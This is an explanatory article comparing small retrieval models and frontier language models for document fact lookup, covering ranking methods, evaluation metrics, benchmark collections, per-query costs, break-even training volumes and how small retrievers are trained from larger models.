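# Small retrieval models and frontier language models for looking up facts in documents: cost, accuracy and where the gap closes

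## What happens when a system looks up a fact in documents, and how is its accuracy measured?

Information retrieval is the field concerned with finding the texts in a collection that help with a query. For most of its history, systems returned a list of documents for a person to read. Now a language model often reads the documents and writes the answer, a combination called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Someone building such a system can use models made for a single step, many of them small, or use a frontier model for that step. A frontier model is one of the strongest general-purpose models of its time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in late 2026. It usually costs more for every word it reads. The steps make different demands on a model, so the benefit of the extra spending has to be assessed separately for each one.

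Suppose an employee asks a search system, "What is the notice period in our contract with Harlow Packaging?" The company keeps 200,000 contracts, letters and invoices. The answer is in clause 14 of one contract: "Either party may terminate this agreement by giving ninety days' notice in writing."

### Indexing and the first stage

Before anyone asks a question, indexing software splits the documents into passages and stores each passage in a form that a search can compare quickly with any query. Splitting can separate an answer from the details that identify it. Harlow's name is on page one of the contract and clause 14 is on page nine, so the passage with the answer may not mention Harlow. Indexing the document's title with each passage partly fixes this. Thakur, Reimers and colleagues (2021) did this for their keyword search in *BEIR* wherever a title existed.

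The first stage searches the whole index for every question, so it has to use little compute. It returns tens or hundreds of candidates.

The classic method is BM25, a formula that scores a passage by the query words it contains. No machine learning goes into it. Abdallah, Holdcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?*, write it as a sum over the words t of the query:

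score = Σ IDF(t) · f · (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ · (1 − b + b · length / average length))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, and IDF(t) is a weight that is higher for words that are rarer in the collection. In an archive full of contracts, "Harlow" has a high weight and "contract" has a weight near zero. The constants k₁ and b control how much repetition and passage length matter. With k₁ = 0.9 and b = 0.4, the settings used by Thakur and colleagues, a word that occurs once in a passage of average length contributes 1.00 times its IDF weight. Two occurrences contribute 1.31 times the weight and ten contribute 1.74 times, with an upper limit of 1.9. In a passage twice the average length, one occurrence contributes 0.84 times the weight.

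BM25 fails when the asker and the author use different words. For example, "How much warning does Harlow need before we leave?" shares no word with clause 14. Thakur and colleagues call this the lexical gap, and embedding models are the usual attempt to close it. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and is trained to give texts about the same matter nearby vectors. It processes the query and each passage separately, so the passage vectors can be computed in advance and stored in the index. At search time, only the short query has to go through the model. The system then compares the query vector with the passage vectors, usually by the cosine of the angle between them.

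A single vector is a crude summary of a passage, so late-interaction models, starting with ColBERT, keep one vector for every token (a word or piece of a word). At search time, the model matches each query token to the most similar token in the passage and adds up these similarities to score the passage. This way, "leave" in a query can match "terminate" in a passage even if the rest of the passage is about something else. Storing a vector for every token makes the index much bigger.

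### Reranking and reading

The candidates now include clause 14, but perhaps at rank 30, below a dozen other suppliers' termination clauses and an employee's notice of resignation. Many systems add a reranker, a model that reorders the candidates by relevance to the query. Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track*, describe this arrangement as a "phase 1" that takes relatively little computation, followed by a "phase 2" that runs the full model on the top few candidates. A reranker can only reorder the candidates it receives, so it cannot recover clause 14 if the first stage missed it.

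Cross-encoders are the standard rerankers. A cross-encoder reads the query and one candidate passage together and returns a score, so every word of the query can affect how the model interprets every word of the passage. Because each score depends on both the query and the passage, it can't be computed before the query arrives, and scoring 100 candidates takes 100 runs of the model for each query.

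Decision models are newer. The company TypeSafe announced the first, Jev, on 15 September 2026. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) defines the input as a pair (s, Q), where s is a state, given as text or structured data, and Q is a set of typed questions about it. For a yes/no question, the model returns the probability of yes. For a choice from a closed list, it returns a probability for each option, and for a score on an ordered scale, a probability for each level. It writes no text. Some of these models are ordinary language models with a different last step, in which each option has a code and the model chooses between options using only its next-token scores for those codes. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) lists two advantages of this approach, that software doesn't have to parse an answer out of generated text and that nobody pays for generated tokens.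 According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), TypeSafe's training goal is that answers with a probability of 80% should be right about 80% of the time.

A decision model can be used as a reranker without being trained on search data. Gruber (2026), in *Decision Models as Rerankers*, does this in two ways. In the first, each request contains the query and one passage and asks whether the passage is relevant. The probability of "yes" becomes the passage's score, so the other candidates can't affect it. In the second, a single request contains all the candidates and asks which is the most relevant. The user pays for the query text only once, but the candidates' probabilities must add up to 1. With 100 candidates, a few take most of the total, and many of the others can end up tied near zero. Gruber keeps tied candidates in their order from the first stage of retrieval.

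Generative language models, the kind behind chatbots, write text one token at a time and can do nearly any of these jobs when given a description of it. As rerankers, they can judge passages one by one, compare them in pairs, pick the best of a small set, or rank a whole batch. Software usually has to parse their text output, and Gruber notes that models do not always follow the format.

The top few passages go to the reader, whichever method ranked them. The reader is the model that answers the question ("ninety days") or fills in fields such as the supplier, the notice period and the required form of notice.

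### Searching in a loop

A single pass may well fail if clause 14 of the contract instead reads "Notice periods are those of the framework agreement", and the ninety days are in that agreement, a separate document signed three years earlier with a different title. The question doesn't mention a framework agreement, and nobody could know that it matters before reading clause 14.

A search agent is a language model that searches repeatedly, with each search depending on what the last one found. In Context-1, an agent built by the search company Chroma (2026), the model writes one or more tool calls at each turn, the surrounding software runs them, and the results are added to the model's input. The agent has four tools. The main one searches the collection with BM25 and embeddings at once, merges the two lists, takes the top 50 results and passes them through a reranker. Another finds exact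 text patterns, a third opens a whole document, and the fourth deletes passages from the model's input. Deletion is needed because the input has a fixed size limit, and three or four searches can fill much of it with irrelevant passages. Once the input passes a certain size, the software rejects every call except deletion. The software also excludes passages the agent has already retrieved from later searches, since agents tend to reuse the same keywords.

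For the Harlow question, the agent would search for the contract, read clause 14, search for the framework agreement between the two firms, read that, and stop. Context-1 then returns a ranked list of documents for another model to answer from, while other agents answer the question themselves. In both cases, the two-stage search runs inside one of the agent's tools, so a frontier model running the loop may still depend on a small embedding model to find everything it reads.

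### Why a general model does not read everything

A frontier model can take in an entire collection along with the question if the collection is small, such as a few hundred pages of contracts, but larger collections don't fit in its input. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) built a test collection for *BrowseComp-Plus* of 100,195 documents averaging 5,179 words, or about 519 million words in total. GPT-6 Astra accepts at most 922,000 tokens of input, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation. Even at one token per word, the collection would fill that input over 560 times, and English usually needs somewhat more. At $8 per million input tokens, the price in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* announcement, reading the collection once would cost more than $4,000, and each new question would require another reading. The collection is also modest by web standards, since *CORE* (2026) uses one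 with 553 million documents.

So general models are used mostly where the amount of text is already small, to rerank a hundred candidates, run the search loop or read the final passages. They mostly aren't used directly for the first stage, where the choice is between smaller and larger embedding models, some of the larger ones built from language models with billions of parameters. There are two partial exceptions. A general model can work on the query before the search, for example by spelling out what a relevant document would have to contain. It can also search raw text without an index. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), an agent does this with ordinary terminal commands that scan the files, and the model reads only their output.

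### Scoring a ranked list

To score a search, someone first has to decide which documents are relevant to each query. Recall@k is the share of all relevant documents that appear in the first k results, and precision is the share of returned documents that are relevant. Neither depends on the order within those results, which Thakur and colleagues argue makes both unsuitable as the only measure for comparing rankings.

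The usual measure of retrieval accuracy is nDCG@10, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results. Each relevant document contributes its relevance grade divided by log₂(rank + 1), which is the full grade at rank 1, 0.631 of it at rank 2 and 0.289 of it at rank 10. The sum of these contributions is the DCG. Dividing it by the DCG of the best possible order gives a score between 0 and 1. Because the sum uses grades, the measure also works when relevance has more than two levels.

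Take the second version of the Harlow question, with two relevant documents, the contract and the framework agreement, each of grade 1. A system that puts them at ranks 1 and 4 has a DCG of 1 + 1/log₂(5) = 1.431. The ideal order has them at ranks 1 and 2, for 1 + 1/log₂(3) = 1.631. The nDCG is 1.431 / 1.631 = 0.877. Here is that system, A, next to two others:

| System | Ranks of the two relevant documents | Recall@10 | Precision@10 | nDCG@10 |
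|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 4 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.877 |
| B | 6 and 9 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.403 |
| C | 1 and 15 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.613 |

B scores higher than C on recall, but lower on nDCG. Which measure is more useful depends on what happens to the results next. If a reranker takes all ten, their order hardly matters, and of the two, only B includes every document needed. If a reader takes only the top three, it gets one of those documents from C and none from B. Even with A, which has an nDCG of 0.877, the reader doesn't get the document at rank 4. If that document is the framework agreement, the reader's input won't include the ninety days.

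### Scoring agents and answers

Chroma's "final answer found" measure is 1 if the documents the agent returns include the one that contains the answer (or several, where the answer needs several), and 0 otherwise. An agent that returns only the framework agreement scores 1, even though its recall is one half. Chroma argues that once the agent has found the answer, further searching mostly serves to verify it. That seems fair for many lookups but less so for a contract, where the ninety days apply only because a clause points to the framework agreement. Chroma also measures trajectory recall, the share of relevant documents the agent came across at any point, separately from the recall of the final output. If trajectory recall is high and output recall is low, the agent found relevant documents but then discarded them.

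None of these numbers measures whether the reader got the fact right. The oldest test for that is exact match, which gives 1 if the answer is the same string as the reference answer, usually after the scoring script has removed capitals and punctuation. This can penalize correct answers. If the reference is "90 days", then "ninety days" scores 0, the same as "thirty days". F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. The answer "90 days written notice" contains both words of the reference (recall 1), and two of its four words match (precision 0.5), so its F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 0.67. Both tests are still used for search agents, for example in *CAFE* (2026). Chroma also reports an F1 but computes it over documents, so the two scores are easy to confuse.

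The alternative is to let a language model compare the answer with the reference, as Chen and colleagues do with GPT-4.1. They also found that string matching can fail on their documents. If a question asks how many publications an author has and the answer is 7, the right document might be a personal page that lists seven papers but never contains the figure. A model can judge such cases sensibly, but it can also make mistakes, so an accuracy from a model judge is slightly less certain than one from a string comparison.

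### The test collections

Many of the measurements in this field come from five collections, which differ considerably in what counts as finding the right document.

TREC DL is the Deep Learning track of TREC, a long-running evaluation of search systems at the US standards institute NIST. Its passage task uses 8.8 million short passages from the web. The 2019 edition has only 43 judged queries and the 2020 edition only 54, but assessors graded many passages for each query on a scale from 0 (unrelated to the query) to 3 (contains the exact answer).

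BEIR, from Thakur and colleagues, combines 18 existing datasets, each with between 3,600 and 15 million documents. They cover nine kinds of task, including fact checking and biomedical search. BEIR is designed to test models out of domain, on kinds of text they were not trained on. Its labels have a known bias because assessors often judged only documents that a keyword search had found, so a system that finds a good document another way may get no credit for it.

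*BRIGHT* (Su, Yen and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 1,384 queries in 12 datasets, where matching a query to a relevant document takes reasoning. Two maths problems count as a match if they use the same theorem, however different they look. For questions from the StackExchange forums, a document counts as relevant if an accepted or highly voted answer cites it and all the annotators found it helpful. Such documents help someone work out an answer but may not state it, so the task is quite different from looking up a stated fact such as a notice period.

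*ViDoRe V3* (Loison, Macé and colleagues, 2026) is probably the closest of the five to the Harlow case. It contains about 26,000 pages of professional documents in English and French, from fields such as finance, energy and human resources, with many tables and charts. Its 3,099 queries exist in six languages, and its labels mark the relevant pages. Many of the queries come from people or models that had seen only a summary of the text, which keeps the page's wording out of the questions.

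BrowseComp-Plus, from Chen and colleagues, contains 100,195 documents and 830 questions for search agents. Each question combines several clues. On average, 6.1 documents hold evidence for a question, and 2.9 of them contain the answer. The collection also includes about 76 documents per question that look relevant but are not. The original set had 1,266 questions. OpenAI's o3 model searched for evidence for them, and people checked and supplemented what it found. Questions were dropped if nobody could find their evidence, which may have made the remaining set a little easier than the original.

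### What counts as small

A model's size is the number of its parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. "Small" has no fixed meaning in this literature. *NanoVDR* (2026) trains a small model with 70 million parameters to imitate a large one with 2 billion. Abdallah and colleagues set the dividing line at 1 billion parameters for embedding models that range from 110 million to 8 billion. Chroma presents Context-1, which has 20 billion parameters, as a small alternative to frontier models. In Gruber's test of rerankers, the models with published sizes range from 22.7 million to 35.1 billion parameters, a factor of about 1,500.

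Vendors generally do not publish the sizes of closed models, including frontier models and several commercial rerankers and decision models. A "small" model is therefore one that is small relative to the model it is compared with in a particular test, and sometimes the only evidence for that is the difference in price.

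## What does one lookup cost, and when does a purpose-built model repay its training?

Vendors sell most language models by the token. They charge one price for the tokens a model reads and a higher one for the tokens it writes, and they give a large discount on cached input, which is text the model has already processed a few minutes earlier. OpenAI works out the charge for a request by multiplying each of the three token counts by its own price and adding the results. One lookup may take several requests, and it also uses an index that somebody has to build and host. The full cost is therefore:

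cost per query = (fresh input × its price + cached input × its price + output × its price) / 1,000,000 + search fees + (indexing + hosting) / queries served

Prices here are in dollars per million tokens, and the token counts cover every request that the query sets off.

Building an index of vectors is cheap. Suppose the archive with the Harlow contract has 200,000 documents averaging 2,000 tokens each, or 400 million tokens in total. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists $0.02 per million tokens for the smaller of its two current embedding models and $0.13 for the larger, so embedding the whole archive would cost $8 or $52. With Perplexity's 0.6-billion-parameter embedding model, which costs $0.004 per million tokens according to LiteLLM's *Perplexity Embeddings* documentation, it would cost $1.60.

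Hosting usually costs more than that. OpenAI's file search tool, which stores an index and searches it, costs $0.10 per gigabyte per day after the first gigabyte, which is free, plus $2.50 per 1,000 searches. If the archive's index takes up 5 gigabytes, storage costs about $12 a month. At 10,000 queries a month, that adds $0.0012 to each query, and the search fee adds $0.0025.

### List prices in late 2026

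The table gives prices in dollars per million tokens. Prices for the large general models come from OpenAI's *Flagship models* page and Anthropic's *Claude Platform* page, both from late November 2026, and from the blogger Simon Willison, who reported that Google would double the price of Gemini 4 Carbon on 1 December. Gruber recorded the reranker and decision-model prices on 13 November.

| Kind of model | Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
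|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.00 | 0.40 | 40.00 |
| General | Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 0.20 | 40.00 |
| General | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 0.20 | 20.00 |
| General | Gemini 4 Carbon | 4.00 | 0.20 | 20.00 |
| General | GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.00 | 0.10 | 10.00 |
| General, cheapest tier | GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| General, cheapest tier | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
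| Embedding | text-embedding-3-large | 0.13 | – | – |
| Embedding | text-embedding-3-small | 0.02 | – | – |
| Reranker | Voyage Rerank 3 | 0.05 | – | – |
| Reranker | bge-reranker-v2-m3 (568 million parameters) | 0.01 | – | – |
| Decision model | Perplexity Decider v1.3 (26.1 billion) | 0.02 | – | – |
| Decision model | Perplexity Decider Flash v1.3 (4.54 billion) | 0.01 | – | – |

Request length and, for open models, the choice of seller can change these costs a lot. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much for any request with more than 100,000 input tokens. Gruber found the open model Qwen3 Reranker 8B for $0.20 per million tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, and for $0.05 from the hosting company DeepInfra.

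The amount of text in a token also varies between models. According to Anthropic's *Pricing* page, Claude models from version 4.7 on split the same text into about 30% more tokens than earlier ones, so comparing prices per token understates their cost relative to older models.

### Reranking with a decision model

In Gruber's test on TREC DL 2019, BM25 supplied 100 short passages for each query. Perplexity Decider v1.2, the predecessor of v1.3 with the same size and price, processed the query and all the passages in one request, using 9,966 tokens per query. At $0.02 per million tokens, that costs $0.0002 per query, or $0.20 per 1,000 queries, with no output to pay for. Asking a separate yes/no question about each passage raises the input to 20,138 tokens per query and the cost to $0.40 per 1,000 queries.

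TREC DL passages are short, averaging under 100 tokens. The same model costs an average of $0.99 per 1,000 queries, with one request per query, across all 35 of Gruber's test sets, some of which have long documents. Reranking whole contracts will probably cost at least that much.

Dedicated rerankers cost more than the decision model on the same TREC DL queries, at $0.45 per 1,000 for Voyage Rerank 3 and $2.50 for Cohere Rerank 4 Pro. If GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest general models, read the same number of tokens, its input alone would cost about $80 per 1,000 queries, 400 times as much as the decision model. Input for the cheapest general models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, would cost only about $1, or about five times as much as the decision model. At a few thousand queries a month, that difference is a few dollars.

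### Two agents with very different bills

Neon, which sells hosted databases, gives a much higher figure for a whole search: about $0.03 and more than 10 seconds for a typical multi-step search with GPT-5.6 Sol. It doesn't publish token counts, but the price limits them. At OpenAI's September price of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, $0.03 pays for 5,000 tokens of fresh input and 500 tokens of output. If the model read all of its input from the cache, at $0.40 per million, the same money would cover 50,000 input tokens and the same output. Neon may have used an earlier, higher price. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026), a note for investors, lists the model's output at $30 per million tokens in July, and at that price $0.03 would cover even fewer tokens.

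The agent in *Beyond Semantic Similarity* used far more. Running on Claude Opus 4.5, it searched the business documents of ViDoRe v3 and consumed 759,400 input tokens and 6,200 output tokens per query. Opus 4.5 costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Without caching, the bill is:

759,400 × $5 / 1,000,000 + 6,200 × $25 / 1,000,000 = $3.80 + $0.16 = $3.95 per query

Most of this cost comes from rereading the same text. A language model keeps nothing between requests, so at every step the software sends it the question, all earlier searches and all their results. If each step adds k tokens, the first request has k tokens, the second 2k and the nth nk. The total is k × n(n + 1) / 2, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the input.

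*Beyond Semantic Similarity* doesn't report how much of the input was cached, so a price with caching needs an assumption. The agent made 9.2 searches per query on average. Suppose it sent 11 requests, nine of them for searches, one for planning and one to hand in its results, and that each added the same amount of text. Then k is about 11,500 tokens, and the last request has about 127,000. Those 127,000 tokens are the only new text in the whole run. The other 633,000 are repeats. Anthropic charges $6.25 per million to write text to the cache of Opus 4.5 and $0.50 to read it back:

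127,000 × $6.25 / 1,000,000 + 633,000 × $0.50 / 1,000,000 + $0.16 = $0.79 + $0.32 + $0.16 = about $1.26 per query

The cache lasts five minutes after each use, and the agent took 136 seconds per query, so the text would stay cached throughout the query. Even if every input token had been read from the cache, which is impossible because tokens must first be written to it, the query would still have cost $0.53.

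Caching saves a larger share of the bill when a model reads far more than it writes. In a worked example from Anthropic, a coding session gets 80% of its input from the cache, but its bill falls by only about a quarter because output accounts for more than half of it. The search agent reads about 120 tokens for each one it writes, so caching cuts its bill by two thirds.

Newer models don't necessarily make this search cheaper. Claude Opus 5.5 costs 20% less per token than Opus 4.5, but it splits text into about 30% more tokens. If Opus 5.5 took the same steps over the same text, the query would cost about $4.10 without caching. With caching it would cost about $1.15, mainly because Anthropic has lowered the price of cache reads to $0.20 per million tokens.

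The two frontier figures, $0.03 and $3.95, differ by a factor of about 130. Token prices explain almost none of that, since Opus 4.5 costs only 25% more per token than GPT-5.6 Sol did in September. Caching could account for a factor of three. The rest comes from the amount of text, which depends on the task. In Neon's example, the question is how early an employee has to book a train and in which class, and a search can stop as soon as it finds the rule in the company handbook. The ViDoRe agent starts with a list of retrieved documents, looks for any that are missing, and has to return a full ranking, so its cost is closer to that of a research task than of a simple lookup. Neon's number is also a rough figure from a company promoting a cheaper alternative, and it isn't based on a test set.

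The number of searches is a poor predictor of an agent's cost. With the open model gpt-oss-120b in place of Opus 4.5, the agent made only 2.4 searches per query but still read 768,900 tokens. The extra tokens must have come from its other requests or from longer results per search. The only reliable way to price an agent is to run it on a sample of real questions and count the tokens.

### What waiting costs

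| Case | Cost per query | Time per query |
|---|---|---|
| Decision model reranks 100 short passages | $0.0002 | 0.61 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol runs a multi-step search | about $0.03 | over 10 s |
| Opus 4.5 agent, no caching | $3.95 | 136 s |
| Opus 4.5 agent, estimate with caching | $1.26 | 136 s |

The first row covers only the reranking. A plain embedding search took 0.67 seconds in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, and adding a reranker like Gruber's would bring the total to a little over a second.

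When an employee has to wait for a search, the waiting time can cost more than the tokens. If an employee costs the company $40 an hour, each second of waiting costs 1.1 cents. A 10-second search then costs $0.11 in working time, nearly four times Neon's price for the search, and a 136-second search costs $1.51. The employee may do something else in the meantime, but not many people switch tasks for 10 seconds.

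Vendors' prices also depend on speed. OpenAI takes 40% off GPT-6.2 Sol for eligible background requests that can wait up to eight hours, and charges three times the normal rate for its fastest mode. Anthropic gives 50% off for batches. These discounts suit jobs like extracting the notice period from every contract overnight, but not an agent with a person waiting. They are awkward for any agent, because each step has to wait for the one before. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* recommends that agents send several searches at once, which shortens the wait and reduces the number of requests that repeat the whole history. In the 11-request example, running the nine searches in groups of three would cut the input by more than half.

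### The break-even volume

A purpose-built model costs money before it answers anything. Let F be that fixed cost, which covers data, training and upkeep. Each query then saves the difference between the large model's cost and the small one's, so the number of queries needed to recover F is:

N = F / (cost per query of the large model − cost per query of the small model)

Neon describes small open models as 100 times cheaper than a frontier model, which would reduce the cost of a $0.03 search to $0.0003. If training costs F = $5,000, the small model repays it after N = 5,000 / 0.0297, or about 168,000 queries. That would take 17 days for a support system with 10,000 queries a day, but more than four and a half years for a legal department with 100 a day, and both models will be long out of date by then.

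A small model would recover the same $5,000 much sooner if it replaced an agent as expensive as the one on Opus 4.5. At a hundredth of the agent's cost per query, it would take about 1,300 queries if the agent runs without caching, or about 4,000 with caching. This assumes that a small model can do the same job, which is much less certain for a long search than for a short one.

N depends heavily on which general model the trained model is compared with. The newer GPT-6.2 Sol costs half as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol did in September, so the same search would cost about $0.015 and N would double to 340,000. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs a fortieth as much as GPT-5.6 Sol did for input, output and cached input. If it could do the search with about the same number of tokens, each query would cost $0.00075, and the trained model would have to answer 11 million queries to repay its $5,000. Before paying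 for training, a team should therefore find the cheapest general model that answers its questions well enough and use that model's cost in the formula, because comparing only with a frontier model may greatly overstate the benefit of training.

Prices also change before a company recovers the cost of its model. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by about 80% in July 2026, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 at 20% below the price of Fable 5.1. If a company runs 30,000 queries a month and saves $891 a month, based on Neon's figures, it would recover $5,000 in 5.6 months. If the rival model's price halved after three months, recovery would take 8.3 months in total. Prices can also rise, as Google's did for Gemini 4 Carbon, but that was the announced end of an introductory offer.

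Unlike the other parts of F, upkeep is a recurring cost. If monitoring and updating the model costs $300 a month, the net saving for the company in the example falls to $591 a month, and it takes 8.5 months to break even. Below about 10,100 queries a month, upkeep exceeds the saving on queries, so the model never pays for itself.

Errors also add to the cost of a lookup. PitchBook argues that an agent's loop and failure rate determine the cost of a task far more than the token price does. If the small model is wrong one percentage point more often than the large one, and each extra error costs more than $2.97 to find and correct, the errors cost more than the $0.0297 saved per query. A wrong notice period in a contract could easily cost more than $2.97. A small model that makes fewer errors than the large one on the kind of documents it was trained on can be worth training even if it saves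 nothing on tokens.

### What training and labelling cost

Published prices for training are low. In September, OpenAI listed training at $5 per million tokens for GPT-4.1 mini and $25 for GPT-4.1. Three passes over 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each use 30 million tokens, which would cost $150 for GPT-4.1 mini and $750 for GPT-4.1. For reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and learns from its scores, OpenAI charged $100 an hour on o4-mini, so 20 hours would cost $2,000.

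Most buyers can no longer get these prices, because OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to new users. Existing customers can use their tuned models only until OpenAI retires the base models, and then they have to pay F again. Running a tuned GPT-4.1 mini costs $0.80 per million input tokens, twice as much as the untuned version and eight times as much as Claude Haiku 5.5. Buyers can instead train an open-weights model on rented hardware. Eight GPUs cost $576 for a day, at an assumed $3 an hour each.

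A language model can write the training questions. Castform, the company whose training service Neon describes, generates them from the customer's own documents. At list prices, it costs $240 to have GPT-6.2 Astra read 10,000 passages of 2,000 tokens each and write 200 tokens about each one. Reinforcement learning also needs many searches during training. Neon describes thousands of attempts with potentially dozens of searches each, and 100,000 searches would cost $250 at OpenAI's file search fee.

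Staff time is the largest training cost. Checking all 10,000 questions at 30 seconds each takes 83 hours, or about $3,300 at $40 an hour. One week of an engineer's time at $100 an hour adds $4,000. With a day of GPU time, the generated questions and the searches, the total is about $8,400, which raises the break-even volume from 168,000 to about 280,000 queries. The $5,000 in the example is therefore realistic only if a team checks just a sample of the questions or already has labelled data.

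### Idle hardware

The $0.0003 per query also holds only if the hardware is busy. A rented GPU costs the same whether or not anyone is searching. At $3 an hour, it needs 100 queries an hour just to match an alternative that costs $0.03 per query, without recovering any of F. That is 73,000 queries and about $2,190 over a full month. If nearly all of those queries arrive during office hours, the GPU has to handle more than 400 an hour then and is idle for the other three quarters of the month.

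To get down to $0.0003 per query, the same GPU would have to serve 10,000 queries an hour, almost three every second, day and night. Few companies search their documents that often. Paying a hosting company by the token usually makes more sense for a small model with low traffic, since the company's customers share the hardware. Switching the GPU off between queries also saves money, but the first person to search then has to wait for the model to load.

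Some models are small enough to run without rented hardware. Gruber ran StartLux-Decision v1.1, a decision model with 9.65 billion parameters, on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, and ran two small rerankers on the same card or partly on an ordinary processor. A company that already owns such a machine pays only for electricity and maintenance.

### Changing models, and models that need no training

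Replacing an embedding model means embedding the whole collection again, because two different models generally produce vectors that cannot be compared with each other. At OpenAI's prices, doing this for the 400 million tokens in the Harlow archive costs only $8 with the smaller model or $52 with the larger. For the 553 million documents in the web collection of *CORE*, at an assumed 1,000 tokens each, it would cost about $11,000 or $72,000. The old index also has to stay online until the new one is ready, so the owner temporarily pays to store both. Rerankers and decision models store nothing in the index, so a team can replace one in an afternoon.

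Reranking often requires no training. Gruber used every decision model without further training, and the best of them matched the best commercial rerankers in the test. Both Perplexity Decider versions have open weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, so a company can run them itself or pay for them by the token. Licences do need checking, since some, such as StartLux-Decision's, prohibit commercial use. The free version of Nvidia's Nemotron reranker on OpenRouter works only if the user lets providers train on the submitted data, which would rule it out for most contract archives.

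With a ready-made model, F is only the cost of testing it. Running all 31 systems in Gruber's comparison once over 6,003 queries cost $489 at list prices. If a team spent $489 on its own tests and then used Perplexity Decider instead of GPT-6.2 Astra to rerank passages as short as those on TREC DL, it would recover the money after about 6,100 queries. If Decider replaced Claude Haiku 5.5 instead, that would take about 600,000 queries.

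## How does a small model learn to retrieve from a larger one?

An embedding model or a reranker learns from examples, each made of a question, a passage that answers it and some passages that don't. Most companies have the documents but not many such examples. The usual solution is to have a larger language model write the questions and judge the passages, then train the small model on the result. Search agents often learn from whole searches instead, through reinforcement learning.

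### Writing the questions

The larger model might write a question from clause 14 of the Harlow contract, such as "How much warning does Harlow Packaging need before we leave?" The question and the clause then form a training pair without human labelling.

Without further guidance, language models write questions that differ from what people type. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Teaching Nemotron Greek*, adapted Nvidia's Nemotron retrieval models to Greek for legal, financial, medical and energy documents. Real users' questions averaged about 176 characters, and roughly a quarter were searches for an exact identifier. Synthetic questions written without examples averaged about 68 characters. Adding real questions to the prompt as examples doubled the gain from reranking over BM25, from 0.040 to 0.081 nDCG@10.

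Lyu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-improving data synthesis can scale embedding-model adaptation across domains and tasks*, automate this tuning of the prompt. Their system starts from about five questions, each paired with a relevant document. It writes trial questions, has a language model criticise them, and revises its own instructions. On FiQA, a collection of financial questions, the early trial questions summarised the documents instead of asking what a user would want to know. Revising the instructions for writing questions and judging passages raised the trained model's nDCG@10 by 23%.

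The model that writes the questions doesn't have to be a frontier model. Lyu and colleagues used a frontier company's model only to refine the instructions, and produced the data with a 30-billion-parameter open model on four consumer graphics cards. In *RAGAL*, Mușetoiu (2026) built a support assistant for a Romanian government agency whose data could not leave the building, and generated questions with a 12-billion-parameter model on a laptop.

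### Choosing the wrong answers

A retrieval model learns more from hard negatives, which are wrong passages that closely resemble the right one, than from unrelated passages. If a question asks about the notice period in one supplier's contract, another supplier's termination clause is a hard negative because it has nearly the same wording but is still wrong. The model would learn little from an invoice for printer paper. To find hard negatives, the training software runs each question through BM25 or an existing embedding model and takes high-ranking passages other than the known answer.

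Some of those passages are correct answers that nobody labelled, such as a second copy of the Harlow contract. Training on them as negatives teaches the small model to rank correct passages lower. *CustomIR* (Paull, 2025) mined negatives with BM25 for questions about company emails and Slack messages, then used a language model to check them. The language model classified 32% of the email negatives and 20% of the Slack negatives as relevant. On the emails, training with the unchecked negatives raised recall@10 by only 0.003, compared with 0.016 for the checked ones.

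A filter that takes less computation uses similarity scores. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), a family of late-interaction models for page images, accepts a negative only if its similarity to the question is below 95% of the right passage's similarity. If clause 14 is the right passage and scores 0.70, a negative must score below 0.665. Another reason for a limit is that a model trained only on near-misses may fail to learn the broader differences between topics, according to *Fantastic (small) Retrievers and How to Train Them* (2025).

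The passage a question was generated from also needs checking, because the question may be vague or miss the passage's point. Lyu and colleagues have a language model grade every candidate passage, including the source, from 0 to 3. Grades 2 and 3 count as right answers, 1 as a hard negative and 0 as an easy one. On 150 test pairs, the model's grades matched the majority of seven human annotators 91% of the time on whether a passage was relevant, but only 69% of the time when the grades also had to separate hard negatives from easy ones. Confusing the two kinds of negative does less harm, since both are wrong answers.

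### The contrastive loss

Training then adjusts the small model so that the question's vector moves closer to the right passage and away from the wrong ones. The standard loss for this, the number that training tries to make small, is InfoNCE:

L = −log [ exp(s(q, p) / τ) / Σ exp(s(q, d) / τ) ]

Here s is the cosine similarity between two vectors, q is the question and p is the right passage. The sum runs over all the passages d in the comparison, including p. The temperature τ is a small constant that controls how much a difference in similarity matters. The fraction is the right passage's share of the total, so the loss is zero if that share is 100%.

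With τ = 0.1 and three passages, the calculation for the Harlow question might look like this:

| Passage | Similarity | exp(similarity / 0.1) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harlow, clause 14 | 0.70 | 1,096.6 | 72.7% |
| Another supplier's termination clause | 0.60 | 403.4 | 26.8% |
| Invoice for printer paper | 0.20 | 7.4 | 0.5% |

The loss is −log(0.727) = 0.318. Without the other supplier's clause, clause 14 would have a share of 99.3% and the loss would be 0.007, so the model would have almost nothing to learn. The loss pushes each wrong passage away in proportion to its share, so it pushes the termination clause 55 times as hard as the invoice. If training moves the similarities of the two clauses to 0.75 and 0.50, the loss falls to 0.083.

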